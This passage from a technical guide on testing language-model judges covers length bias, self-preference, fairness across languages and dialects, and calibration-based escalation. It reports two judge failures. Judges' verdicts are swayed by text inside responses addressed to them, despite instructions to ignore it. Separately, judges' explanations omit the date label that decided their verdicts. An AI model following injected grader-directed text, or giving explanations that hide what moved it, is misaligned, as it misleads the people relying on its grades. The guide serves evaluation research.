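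The largest figures may be too high, since they come from a sample of 1,350 pairs. Subramanian also ran four of the models on all 11,943 pairs and found gaps of 9 to 17 points, compared with 13 to 23 on the sample. Elaborate responses also differ from the others in more than length, so the measure covers style in general.

The padding tests in the October study help to separate the effect of length from that of elaboration. The tests added redundant sentences to responses, and most judges penalized the padding. When the better response was padded, accuracy fell from 97% to 85% for the median 2026 language-model judge and from 99% to 94% for the median decision model. GPT-3.5 Turbo instead rewarded padding wherever it appeared. Recent judges thus seem to mark down repetition but favour rich detail, and a single number for "length bias" can't describe both. A tester should try both a repetitive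 and an elaborate version of the same response.

Padding can change what a sentence claims. Chen and colleagues asked three people whether padded scientific sentences claimed more than the originals. In a first batch of 46 sentences, the majority said yes for 67.4%, because filler such as "as is well known" is itself a claim. Filtering out such phrases reduced the share to 10.9%, but the three people still disagreed too often, so the researchers dropped padding from their set of harmless edits.

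The test items can also favour longer or shorter responses. RewardBench kept the preferred responses from being longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues found that this only reversed the problem, since a program that always picks the shorter response is right on 59.7% of the pairs. The scores for always picking the longer response and always picking the shorter one belong beside the score for always picking the first.

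### Preference for a judge's own family

A judge may favour responses that it or a related model wrote. Deleting the models' names doesn't prevent this, because the judge may prefer the writing itself. Win rates alone don't reveal the preference either, since those models may write better responses, so the tester needs a separate estimate of quality.

Casu and colleagues took that estimate from the other judges. They adapted a regression that Spiliopoulou and colleagues devised in 2025 to detect family preference:

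score = α + β × consensus + γ × own + λ × related

The consensus is the average score the other judges gave the same response. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the response and 0 otherwise, and "related" is 1 if a different but related model wrote it. γ is the extra credit a judge gives its own responses, and λ is the extra credit it gives responses from related models. Six judges each answered 150 prompts and then rated all 900 answers from 1 to 10.

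In this study, "related" models were those that generated text in the same way, by diffusion or one token at a time, rather than those from the same family. Self-preference appeared among both kinds of model. But two of the six judges gave lower scores to answers from other models of their own kind, so a tester can't assume that judges favour related models. To test for family preference, a tester could replace the "related" indicator with one for model family.

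The consensus probably makes self-preference look somewhat larger than it is. When judge A rates an answer by model B, the consensus includes B's rating of its own answer, but when A rates its own answer, the consensus includes no self-rating. Suppose all six judges add one point to their own answers and otherwise agree. The consensus on other models' answers is then 0.2 points too high, and the regression estimates γ as 1.2 instead of 1. Excluding each model's rating of its own answer from every consensus fixes this. Detecting a preference that all the judges share would still require human labels.

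Comparing the judge's preferences with human labels is a simple way to test whether it favours a model family. If people prefer the family's responses in 50% of a set of pairs and the judge prefers them in 58%, the judge favours that family by 8 percentage points on those pairs. When comparing models from several families, it is safer to use a judge from none of them.

### Whether judges mention the cues that moved them

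*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading a judge's explanations, which would take less work than running experiments, shows what influenced it. The study used six judges, including three open models with 27 to 235 billion parameters. They compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories. A line after each pair gave false information about the responses, for example that one dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, and a second run swapped the labels. The shift below is how much more often a judge chose a response when it was labelled with the recent date.

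| Judge | Material | Shift towards "2025" | Explanations that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Factual explanations | 37 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Factual explanations | 37 points | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Stories | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual explanations | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | 29 points | 5% |

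An old date can be a fair reason to doubt a factual explanation, but it is hardly a reason to reject a story. Claude 3 Haiku's verdict followed the date label on at least 71 of the 100 story pairs. The date must have decided at least one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs, so at least 35% of the model's explanations would have mentioned the date if they were honest, but none did.

When a label changes few verdicts, its absence from most of an evaluator's explanations is weaker evidence that they omit a real influence. On factual explanations, labelling one response as human and the other as machine-written shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by only 6 points, so only a few explanations of its verdicts needed to mention the label. A mention doesn't prove influence either, because Gemma and Qwen often mentioned other labels that barely changed their verdicts. An evaluator's explanations can suggest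 cues to test, but they can't replace the test, and decision models don't write any.

Responses may also contain text addressed to the judge. Subramanian found that such text changed almost none of some models' correct verdicts but a large share of others'. One of the most accurate decision models was also the most susceptible, so high accuracy does not guarantee resistance. Many models were swayed even though every prompt told them to ignore instructions inside the responses. A judge needs a separate test for this weakness before it grades text from users or from a model that is rewarded in training for high grades.

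### When the verdict should change

A judge that never changes its verdict would pass every test for irrelevant cues, so Chen and colleagues also made edits that change the correct verdict. They report both invariance, the share of verdicts that stay the same after a harmless edit, and sensitivity, the share that change when they should. A judge that never changes its verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while one that changes it after every edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. A report needs both figures because averaging them would give each of these useless judges 0.5.

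The harmful edits either widened the scope of a scientific claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, or made it more confident, for example by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". The harmless edits changed the format, register or clause order. Three people, who didn't know which sentence in each pair had been edited, judged whether the claim had become broader or more confident. The study kept only edits whose intended effect the majority confirmed, which left 246 of the 288 harmful edits and 96 of the 190 harmless ones.

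Each judge gave a score, and Chen and colleagues set the cut-off for a changed verdict so that every judge's invariance was at least 0.90. The judges differed widely from one another, which the averages given earlier (0.945 for invariance and 0.319 for sensitivity) don't show. The last column of the table subtracts verdict changes under harmless edits from those under harmful edits, much as the excess subtracts changes under repetition.

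| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity | Sensitivity minus changes under harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.478 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.376 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.353 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.267 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.151 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.072 |

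Llama 4 Scout ties for first place on invariance and comes last on sensitivity. Someone who tested only with irrelevant cues would have rated it among the best judges, although it missed nine out of ten changes that mattered.

The judges detected 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier or extended a claim to a new field, but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. A judge like this, used to catch exaggeration in summaries, would probably miss most cases in which "may improve" has become "improves". The invariance figure is probably somewhat too high, because it rests on only three kinds of harmless edit, and testing more kinds could only reveal more failures.

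CALM also contains a test in which the verdict should change, and judges do far better on it. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better response with nonsensical reasoning but kept its correct final answer. The median decision model changed its verdict on 96% of these pairs. But the nonsense is easy to spot. In the problem about the pen, for example, the new reasoning refers to unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale. A judge that catches this may still miss one wrong step in an otherwise sound solution.

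The harmful edits in a test set should therefore be about as small as the harmless ones. It is worth rerunning both kinds after any attempt to reduce a bias, such as a new instruction to ignore tone or length, because a judge can change fewer verdicts by becoming less sensitive to all edits, including the harmful ones.

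## Testing fairness across languages and groups of people

A writer's language, dialect or identity should not affect a judge's verdict, and neither should padding or a fake citation. Language, dialect and identity need separate tests because the errors they cause fall on the same people every time. A judge is fair to two groups if, for work of equal quality, it is equally accurate for both and makes each type of error equally often.

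### Equal accuracy with unequal errors

In the example below, members of two groups each submit 100 right and 100 wrong answers to the same judge.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 95 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Wrong answers caught | 75 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Right answers rejected | 5 | 25 |

The judge is equally accurate for both groups but rejects five times as many right answers from group B as from group A. In an exam, that would be unfair to group B.

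Accuracy can differ between two groups even if the judge's acceptance and detection rates are the same for both, because accuracy also depends on each group's mix of right and wrong answers. A tester should therefore compare acceptance and detection rates between groups, as well as accuracy. A pairwise judge has neither rate, but the tester can compare its accuracy on pairs where group A wrote the better response with its accuracy on pairs where group B did.

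### Two test designs

One way to test fairness is to give the judge matched items, which differ only in language, dialect or a stated identity. If the two versions are equally good, and the verdict changes between them more often than it does when the judge is rerun on the same item, the difference in language, dialect or identity is the cause. Matched items can't show how the judge handles each group's ordinary writing, because a translation is often stiffer than text originally written in that language.

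The other design measures accuracy separately for each group, on real work, against labels from that group's own raters. This shows how well the judge serves each group in practice, but a gap can have causes other than the judge. One group may have harder questions or less careful raters. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of yes/no questions in two languages. The raters are right 95% of the time in one language and 80% in the other, and their errors are independent of the judge's. Measured accuracy is then

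0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%

in the first language and

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 74%

in the second. Using several raters per item shrinks this false gap, and reporting how well the raters agree in each group helps readers interpret the rest.

### The same questions in fifteen languages

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on 11,478 multiple-choice questions that professional translators had translated into 14 languages besides English. Each judge chose between the right answer and a wrong one, with no reference answer and an instruction to ignore the language. One of the seven, M-Prometheus-14B, is a small judge trained to grade in many languages.

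When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. Two of the larger judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, did little better than guessing in those last two. The gaps were widest in subjects such as psychology and business and narrowest in mathematics and engineering. The questions were the same in every language, so the gaps can't be due to question difficulty, though they might be due to translation quality. The judges also had to know the answers, so the test measures knowledge in each language as well as fairness in grading.

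Pairs with one English answer and one in another language show which language a judge prefers. The measure is

preference for English = accuracy when the English answer is right − accuracy when the other answer is right

For example, a judge that is right 90% of the time when the English answer is right and 70% of the time when the Hindi answer is right has a 20-point preference for English. If each language has the right answer in half the pairs, the judge picks English in (90% + 30%) / 2 = 60% of pairs instead of 50%. You can't see this preference from its overall accuracy, which is 80%.

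Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in another language, Aya Expanse 32B still favoured English answers for almost every language, while M-Prometheus-14B nearly always favoured answers in the language of the question. Either preference counts as an error here because the judges were told to disregard language, although someone who asks in Hindi may well want an answer in Hindi. M-Prometheus was also relatively weak at comparing answers across languages, perhaps because it was trained only on pairs of answers in the same language.

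### When one pass mark serves every language

A judge can rank responses correctly within each language and still grade some languages more generously. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested eight evaluators, including M-Prometheus-14B and three reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on RewardBench pairs in 23 languages. The prompted judges' average scores for the same content differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a five-point scale. Almost every evaluator scored Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic near the top and English, French, Italian and Spanish near the bottom.

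The difference matters when a developer sets one pass mark for all languages. The study set it at the median score and counted the share of all responses that passed. On safety items, one of the 8-billion-parameter reward models performed as follows:

| | English | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 93% | 87% |
| Responses above the pass mark | 23% | 67% |

If the study scored both responses in every pair, half of all responses were the better one in their pair. In that case, at most 46% of the better responses passed in English, and at least 34% of the worse ones passed in Ukrainian. One poor reply to a loaded question about free speech failed in English with a score of −4.51 but passed in Ukrainian with +3.57.

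Reward models may be especially prone to this because they usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which don't set a consistent scoring level across prompts. The gap between the most and least generously graded languages was smaller for text-writing judges but still large, at 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 30 to 33 for Qwen3-32B.

*Fairness or Fluency?* cites four studies with the opposite result, in which judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. A tester therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to measure the shift for each judge.

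The obvious remedy is to set a separate pass mark for each language, but this requires software that identifies the language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* wrapped Hindi content in English text, and the software labelled 44% of these mixed prompts as English. Those prompts then got the lower English pass mark, and the share of responses that passed rose from 50% to 75%.

### Testing against each language's own raters

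Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) used the second design in *PRIMEAPE*. Fifteen people with native or near-native language skills compared 2,205 pairs of chatbot replies in seven languages. They chose the better reply or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The chatbots wrote separate replies in each language, so the pairs aren't translations of one another.

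The table shows accuracy averaged over the five criteria for three small judges and the study's best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figures in brackets are the share of each judge's verdicts that the parser could read. Unreadable verdicts count as errors.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9% (31%) | 21% (69%) | 18% (52%) | 59% | 65% |
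| French | 56% (100%) | 38% (95%) | 43% (95%) | 64% | 76% |
| Hindi | 47% (80%) | 30% (63%) | 41% (83%) | 83% | 61% |
| Norwegian | 24% (67%) | 32% (98%) | 17% (46%) | 66% | 64% |
| Spanish | 31% (84%) | 34% (97%) | 29% (98%) | 69% | 71% |
| Urdu | 36% (94%) | 32% (85%) | 32% (63%) | 68% | 56% |
| Yoruba | 19% (56%) | 6% (13%) | 1% (2%) | 73% | 69% |

The small judges do badly in every language, but the table can't be used to rank the languages. Qwen2.5-7B has its lowest score in English, where the parser could read fewer than a third of its verdicts. Some of the unreadable verdicts are due to the prompt. Phi-4-mini gave readable verdicts on 46% of the Norwegian items with the prompt used for the table and 98% with another. But in Yoruba it stayed below 5% with all three prompts the study tried.

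Llama 3.1 8B also failed in Yoruba, mainly because it didn't give usable verdicts. About 46% of the verdicts the parser could read were right, compared with 31% to 48% in the other languages. The instructions in the Yoruba prompts were also in Yoruba, so a tester could try English instructions with Yoruba responses before rejecting the judge.

The raters may account for some of the differences between languages. They rated 95.1% of French pairs as ties on naturalness, but only 2.5% of Hindi pairs. French replies are unlikely to be that much more alike, so the raters probably used the tie option differently. Most judges call far fewer ties than people do, which lowers their scores most in languages where raters call many ties. Only one person labelled each pair and another reviewed the label, so the study couldn't measure agreement between raters. Mikhailov and colleagues caution that language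 alone may not explain the differences.

Position bias also varies by language. The average preference for the first response was two to three times as strong in English, Norwegian and Spanish as in Hindi, Yoruba and French. A swap test in English therefore can't replace a test in each language the judge will grade.

### Identity notes and a neutral control

A stated identity is the easiest trait to test with matched items. In their bias tests, Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence saying that one assistant identifies as, for example, Black, female or a refugee. They tested six such identities and used "software engineer" as the neutral control.

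For the median decision model, the identity notes changed 3 verdicts per 100 beyond chance and the neutral note changed 4. The median model kept 94% to 96% of its verdicts with each of the six identities and 95% with "software engineer". Without the neutral note, a tester could have mistaken the effect of an extra sentence for prejudice.

Kev-4B may be an exception. The identity notes changed 9 of its verdicts per 100 (95% interval 7 to 10), and the neutral note changed 5 (4 to 7). It was the only decision model that exceeded the study's threshold for bias on this test, but more than half of the effect may come from adding any note. A direct test of the difference would help settle whether the remaining 4 verdicts per 100 are a reaction to identity.

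Lukassen and colleagues warn against using these results to certify a judge as fair. In real text, readers usually infer identity from names, topics or dialect, and a judge that ignores an explicit identity label might still react to these cues.

### Dialect and second-language writing

Very little has been published on how judges with up to 14 billion parameters grade dialect or second-language writing. The closest dialect study, *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), tested reward models on matched texts in African American Language and mainstream American English. On average, the models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on the African American Language texts.

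*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six language models preferred standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English. This only suggests that a judge built on such a model might score dialect lower, because the models were continuing text rather than grading it. The paper also argues that machine-generated dialect understates the effect seen with real text. Testers should therefore start with text by speakers of the dialect and then write a standard English version of it.

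The best evidence on second-language writing concerns a larger model. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, fine-tuned to score essays, on 12,100 English essays from the TOEFL exam, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The model's scores matched the examiners' band (low, medium or high) for 77.8% of essays.

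Examiners had rated 61.2% of the German speakers' essays high but only 17.1% of the Japanese speakers', so comparing overall accuracy by first language would have been misleading. Gayed instead compared essays within each band. In every band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian ones.

Some of that difference may reflect the quality of the essays. The medium band covers scores from 2.5 to 3.5, and a group that writes better overall probably has more of its medium essays near the top of the band. A fair scorer would also give that group higher scores. The public data contain only the bands, so separating bias from quality would require the examiners' original scores or new ratings.

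### Whose ratings set the standard

Many projects don't recruit raters from each group, so they can't test the judge against those groups' own ratings. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers. Of these, 23 checked the judge against human judgments or known labels in at least one language, but not always in the languages that most needed it. One team built a judge for dialogue in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers had no such check, and three of those graded text in low-resource languages. The review recommends having people check at least a small sample in each language and reporting how the project chose them, along with their languages and expertise.

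Those details matter because groups of raters can disagree, and a majority vote then reflects the larger group. Suppose eight speakers of standard English and two speakers of a dialect rate each reply written in that dialect. Members of each group agree among themselves, but the two groups disagree on 30% of the replies. The majority label is always the one chosen by the eight standard English speakers, so a judge that always matches it agrees with the dialect speakers on only 70% of replies. Reporting agreement with each group separately would reveal this gap.

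The purpose of the grading determines which group should set the standard. If a chatbot serves people who speak a dialect, their ratings should count, since other raters may mistake the dialect's ordinary grammar for errors. In an exam on formal academic English, trained examiners are the right standard because they can reasonably penalize the same grammar, but the rubric should make this explicit. Neither group's preferences should decide whether a factual answer is correct.

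### How many items a group comparison needs

Detecting a modest gap between groups takes far more items than measuring overall accuracy. For separate sets of items, the number needed per group is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the judge's accuracies for the two groups. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level. If accuracy averages 85% and the gap is 5 points, the accuracies are 87.5% and 82.5%, and

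n = 7.85 × (0.109 + 0.144) / 0.0025 ≈ 800

| Gap in accuracy, around an average of 85% | Items per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 |
| 5 points | 800 |
| 3 points | 2,200 |
| 2 points | 5,000 |

Detecting a 5-point gap in acceptance rates around the same average takes 800 correct answers per group, or 1,600 items per group if half the answers are wrong.

Most multilingual judge benchmarks are too small to test fairness across languages. PRIMEAPE has between 86 and 200 pairs in each language other than English, and these come from about 20 instructions per language, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated pairs. According to Mikhailov and colleagues, MM-Eval has 4,981 pairs in 18 languages, an average of 277 per language, and MENLO has 6,423 pairs in 47 languages, an average of 137. M-RewardBench is an exception, with 2,869 pairs per language.

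Matched items reduce the number needed because both versions are equally difficult. What matters then is the share of items, d, on which the judge is right for one version and wrong for the other:

n = 7.85 × (d − gap²) / gap²

To detect a gap of 5 points, the test needs about 460 matched items if d is 15% and about 310 if d is 10%. Each item requires two judgments, one for each version.

Testing many groups increases the risk of a false alarm. Fifteen languages form 105 pairs, and about five of these would show a significant gap by chance even if the judge treated all languages equally. The tester should choose the main comparisons in advance or correct for the number of tests.

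A test with only 200 items per group can still rule out very large gaps in accuracy. At 85% accuracy, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 7 points, so a measured gap of zero is compatible with a real gap of up to 7 points in either direction. The report should give that interval instead of saying that the test found no bias.

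## Checking the judge's confidence and deciding when to escalate

A small judge makes more mistakes than a large one, but many of them are on items it was unsure about. If its confidence identifies those items, a developer can accept the confident verdicts and escalate the rest to a stronger judge or a person. Jev costs so little compared with GPT-6 Astra that the share of items escalated determines nearly the whole bill.

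A decision model returns its confidence as a probability. A chat model can give a number if prompted, and with a reward model, testers can use the gap between the two scores. Testers need to check all of these numbers against reference labels before relying on them.

### Three statistics on ten verdicts

The two invented judges below give the same ten verdicts, seven of them right. They differ only in their stated confidence.

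| Verdicts | Outcome | Judge P's confidence | Judge Q's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Right | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 7 | Right | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 8 to 10 | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.70 |

To calculate the calibration error, a tester sorts the verdicts into bands of similar confidence and compares each band's accuracy with its average confidence:

calibration error = sum over bands of (verdicts in band / all verdicts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

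Judge P was right on all six verdicts at 0.90 confidence and on one of the four at 0.60, so its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.20. Judge Q has a single confidence band, where its confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so its error is 0.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

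Judge P: (6 × 0.1² + 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.13

Judge Q: (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Seven correct and three wrong verdicts form 21 pairs. Judge P gave the correct verdict more confidence in 18 pairs and tied in 3, so its AUROC is 19.5 / 21 = 0.93. Judge Q tied in all 21, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

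Judge Q is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is useless for escalation. Suppose the budget covers four items and the stronger judge is always right. Escalating Judge P's four least confident verdicts fixes all three mistakes. With Judge Q, the tester has to pick the four at random, which fixes 1.2 mistakes on average and raises accuracy only to 82%. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. A tester can rescale a judge's confidence without changing the order of its verdicts, but rescaling can't rank verdicts that the original confidence doesn't separate.

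Estimating calibration error also requires a fair number of items. With 100 items spread evenly over five bands of confidence between 0.5 and 1, even a perfectly calibrated judge would show an error of about 0.07 by chance.

### How well calibrated real judges are

Subramanian measured the calibration of 14 decision models and four generative judges, which wrote their confidence as a number. Four of the decision models (Jev, DReX-Max, d1-ultra and d1) had calibration errors between 0.019 and 0.031. The generative judges' errors ranged from 0.038 to 0.087.

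| Judge | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 0.019 | 0.119 |
| pplx-decider (27 billion parameters) | 0.038 | 0.126 |
| Kev-4B | 0.058 | 0.184 |
| Clef (27 billion parameters) | 0.132 | 0.179 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.056 | 0.160 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 0.075 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 0.038 | 0.068 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 0.087 | 0.061 |

Opus has the highest calibration error of the generative judges but the best Brier score in the table. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, and Opus was wrong on only about 7% of these verdicts. With so few mistakes, overconfidence alone could have produced a calibration error of at most 0.07. Opus's error was higher, so it must have been underconfident on some items, which is a mild fault in a judge.

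The two reasoning judges evaluated only JudgeBench and LLMBar pairs, while the others also evaluated MT-Bench and RM-Bench pairs, so the two groups' figures aren't strictly comparable. The gap between 0.019 and 0.031 is also too small to choose a model by.

AUROC matters more for escalation. Across five benchmarks, it was 0.71 to 0.88 for Jev, 0.71 to 0.90 for pplx-decider, and 0.63 to 0.81 for the much smaller Kev-4B.

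### Why a harder benchmark needs more escalation

Subramanian then combined three of the decision models with Opus. The study used 30% of the prompts to find the lowest confidence threshold that kept accuracy within one point of Opus's, then applied that threshold to the other 70%. The last column shows what escalating the same share of items at random would achieve.

| First judge | Benchmark | Alone | Opus alone | Combined | Escalated | Random escalation |
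|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider | LLMBar | 90.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 17% | 90.3% |
| Jev | LLMBar | 87.5% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 10% | 88.0% |
| Kev-4B | LLMBar | 78.2% | 91.7% | 91.0% | 80% | 88.9% |
| pplx-decider | JudgeBench | 81.5% | 94.4% | 91.5% | 41% | 86.7% |
| Jev | JudgeBench | 81.5% | 94.4% | 92.3% | 60% | 89.2% |
| Kev-4B | JudgeBench | 65.3% | 94.4% | 89.5% | 67% | 84.9% |

The accuracy lost by not sending everything to the stronger judge is

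loss = share accepted × (stronger judge's accuracy on accepted items − first judge's accuracy on them)

On LLMBar, pplx-decider alone trailed Opus by only 1.7 points, so it could keep most of its verdicts at little risk. On JudgeBench it trailed by 12.9 points. Accepting its verdicts on 59% of those pairs and escalating the rest lost 2.9 points compared with using Opus for every pair. Opus was about 5 points better on the accepted pairs and about 24 points better on the escalated ones. The confidence scores did help identify the pairs where pplx-decider was closer to Opus, but a first judge that often can't solve the problem has fewer verdicts worth keeping.

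The most quotable result, on LLMBar, is also the weakest evidence. The gain from 90.0% to 91.7% is about five of the roughly 290 test pairs. On JudgeBench, escalating based on pplx-decider's confidence beat escalating at random by nearly 5 points, or about a dozen pairs.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern with an earlier version of Jev and GPT-6 Astra as the stronger judge. On 4,850 items, the two were almost equally accurate where Jev's confidence was at least 0.9 (94.7% and 94.4%), while GPT-6 was 7 points more accurate on the rest. With the threshold fixed in advance at 0.9, the combination escalated 25% of new RewardBench pairs and 65% of new JudgeBench pairs. Jev made more mistakes on JudgeBench, and its confidence was also a poorer guide to them there, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.88 on RewardBench.

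Over both sets, the combination scored 93.4% at 41% of GPT-6's fee, while GPT-6 alone scored 92.5%. The combination's lead may not be real. It comes from RewardBench, where a team member reviewed disputed items in a sample of 400 pairs without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. Of the 29 pairs on which GPT-6 and Jev disagreed, the reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 17 and with Jev on 5. It is safer to conclude that the combination roughly matched GPT-6 for less than half the money.

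General chat models that developers can run themselves did worse as first judges. Under the same procedure, Qwen3-32B kept only 23% of RewardBench pairs and 4% of JudgeBench pairs, so using it first saves little. Some of these models are also confident in verdicts that change when the two responses are swapped. For Qwen3.5-27B, 70% of these reversals came with a confidence of at least 0.9. Averaging its probabilities over both orders raised its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.83, so the second call is worth making for such a judge.

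### Calibrated confidence that says nothing

*CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested a real model that closely resembles Judge Q. This open 8-billion-parameter decision model picks the answer whose numerical representation is most similar to the question's. It scored between 47.5% and 59.3% on sets of answer pairs, where guessing scores 50%. Its raw confidence was far too high, with calibration errors of 0.235 to 0.402.

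One correction, temperature scaling, fixed almost all of that. It divides a judge's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a constant T, which a tester fits on labelled items. This T is unrelated to the temperature that controls randomness. Nandakishore fitted a T of 20.1, which turns a confidence of 0.99 (log-odds of 4.6) into 0.56 (log-odds of 0.23). The calibration error fell to 0.062 or less on all six benchmarks.

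The corrected confidence accurately reflects that the judge is close to guessing. But its AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.61, because dividing by a constant doesn't change how the items are ranked. Nandakishore paired the model with Qwen3-32B, using a threshold that kept 97% of Qwen3-32B's accuracy on labelled items. On new items, that threshold sent 92% to 100% of them to Qwen3-32B. The combination scored 85.4% on RewardBench, compared with 84.8% for random escalation and 86.8% for Qwen3-32B alone.

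A correction fitted on one kind of item may also fail on another. Li and colleagues fitted a separate T for Jev on each of three datasets and got 0.65, 2.15 and 4.45. On new items from the same datasets, the correction improved the probabilities for one dataset and worsened them for the other two. The fitting sets were small, which probably explains much of this.

The worst failures combine high confidence with near-random verdicts. On 200 general chatbot responses with no source text to check them against, Jev matched the human labels 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its AUROC was 0.498, so no threshold would have helped. GPT-5.4 did little better. Faulty labels may partly explain these results, since a human check of question-answering items from the same collection found that most of the "errors" Jev and GPT-6 shared were labeling mistakes.

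### Good calibration does not prevent bias

Lukassen and colleagues object that calibration is a poor guide to bias. They compared the calibration of eight decision models with the share of verdicts that irrelevant cues changed, beyond what chance would explain. Perplexity Decider and D1 tied for the lowest calibration error on ordinary user questions, at 0.07, yet cues changed 11 to 12 of every 100 verdicts they gave. Solar Decide had the highest calibration error, at 0.25, but the lowest average bias, at 8 verdicts per 100.

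Eight models are too few to show how the two properties relate, and Solar's noisy verdicts make its bias hard to measure. The stronger argument is that a calibration test uses the original prompts, so a judge can be right on 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence and still follow a fake citation when one is added.

Low confidence helps identify verdicts that many cues could change. In most of the tests, cues changed 30% of the verdicts that decision models gave with confidence below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Each additional 0.1 of confidence roughly halved the odds of a change. Escalating verdicts below a confidence threshold would therefore catch many of the affected items. The exceptions were an emotional tone and a fake citation on the better response, which changed even confident verdicts.

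An elaborate wrong answer has a similar effect. Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.84 for Jev when both RM-Bench responses had the same style, and 0.76 when the wrong response was more elaborate. Escalation can't replace the bias tests, because a judge's confidence may still be high when it is misled.

### Calibration within each group

Suppose a judge gives 200 verdicts, each with a confidence of 0.80, and 160 are right. Its calibration error is zero. But suppose it picked the longer response in 100 of those pairs and was right 65 times, and picked the shorter response in the other 100 and was right 95 times. Then it is overconfident when it picks the longer response and underconfident when it picks the shorter one. Multicalibration requires the judge's confidence to match its accuracy within every group of items, at every level of confidence.

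*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to pairwise judging. Its method, CallM, corrects the judge's confidence afterwards without changing the judge. It uses pairs with human labels to learn where the confidence is wrong and by how much, based on the confidence itself and an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text) of the difference between the two responses. A group's bias is the largest gap, in any confidence band, between the judge's average probability for the first response and the share of pairs in which people preferred it.

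The paper proves three main results:

- CallM can limit the bias of a group that nobody has named, provided that the embedding captures the pattern of the judge's errors in that group. It need not reveal which items belong to the group.
- If the embedding captures neither the errors nor the group, the bias can survive. Take a judge that always gives 50%, and a group containing half of the pairs. If people prefer the first response in 60% of pairs inside the group and 40% outside it, the judge is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 10 points in each half. Telling CallM which items belong to the group removes this obstacle, though the guarantee is weaker for rare groups.
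- Correcting the confidence can raise accuracy, because a probability that crosses 50% reverses the verdict. The gain is at least the share of verdicts changed × (2 × their average new confidence − 1), minus an allowance for imperfect calibration. If CallM changes 10% of verdicts and its average confidence in the new ones is 0.65, the gain is at least 3 points minus that allowance.

In tests on five datasets with a 30-billion-parameter judge, CallM cut the worst group error by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best of the other methods cut it by 36%, 22% and 31%. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. Naming the groups lowered the error further in every comparison. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, naming them helped in ten of twelve comparisons. On one set of chatbot votes, the small judge's position error fell from 8.3% to 3.7%.

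These gains required many labels. CallM was trained on four fifths of each dataset, about 59,000 pairs in the largest and 570 in the smallest, MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, position error was still 13.4% and accuracy only matched the best alternative. With tens of thousands of human votes and an embedding of both responses, CallM may be learning to predict human preferences as well as correcting the judge. The paper compares it with methods that rescale confidence using the same labels, but those can't use the content of the responses, so an ordinary classifier trained on the same inputs would be a better comparison.

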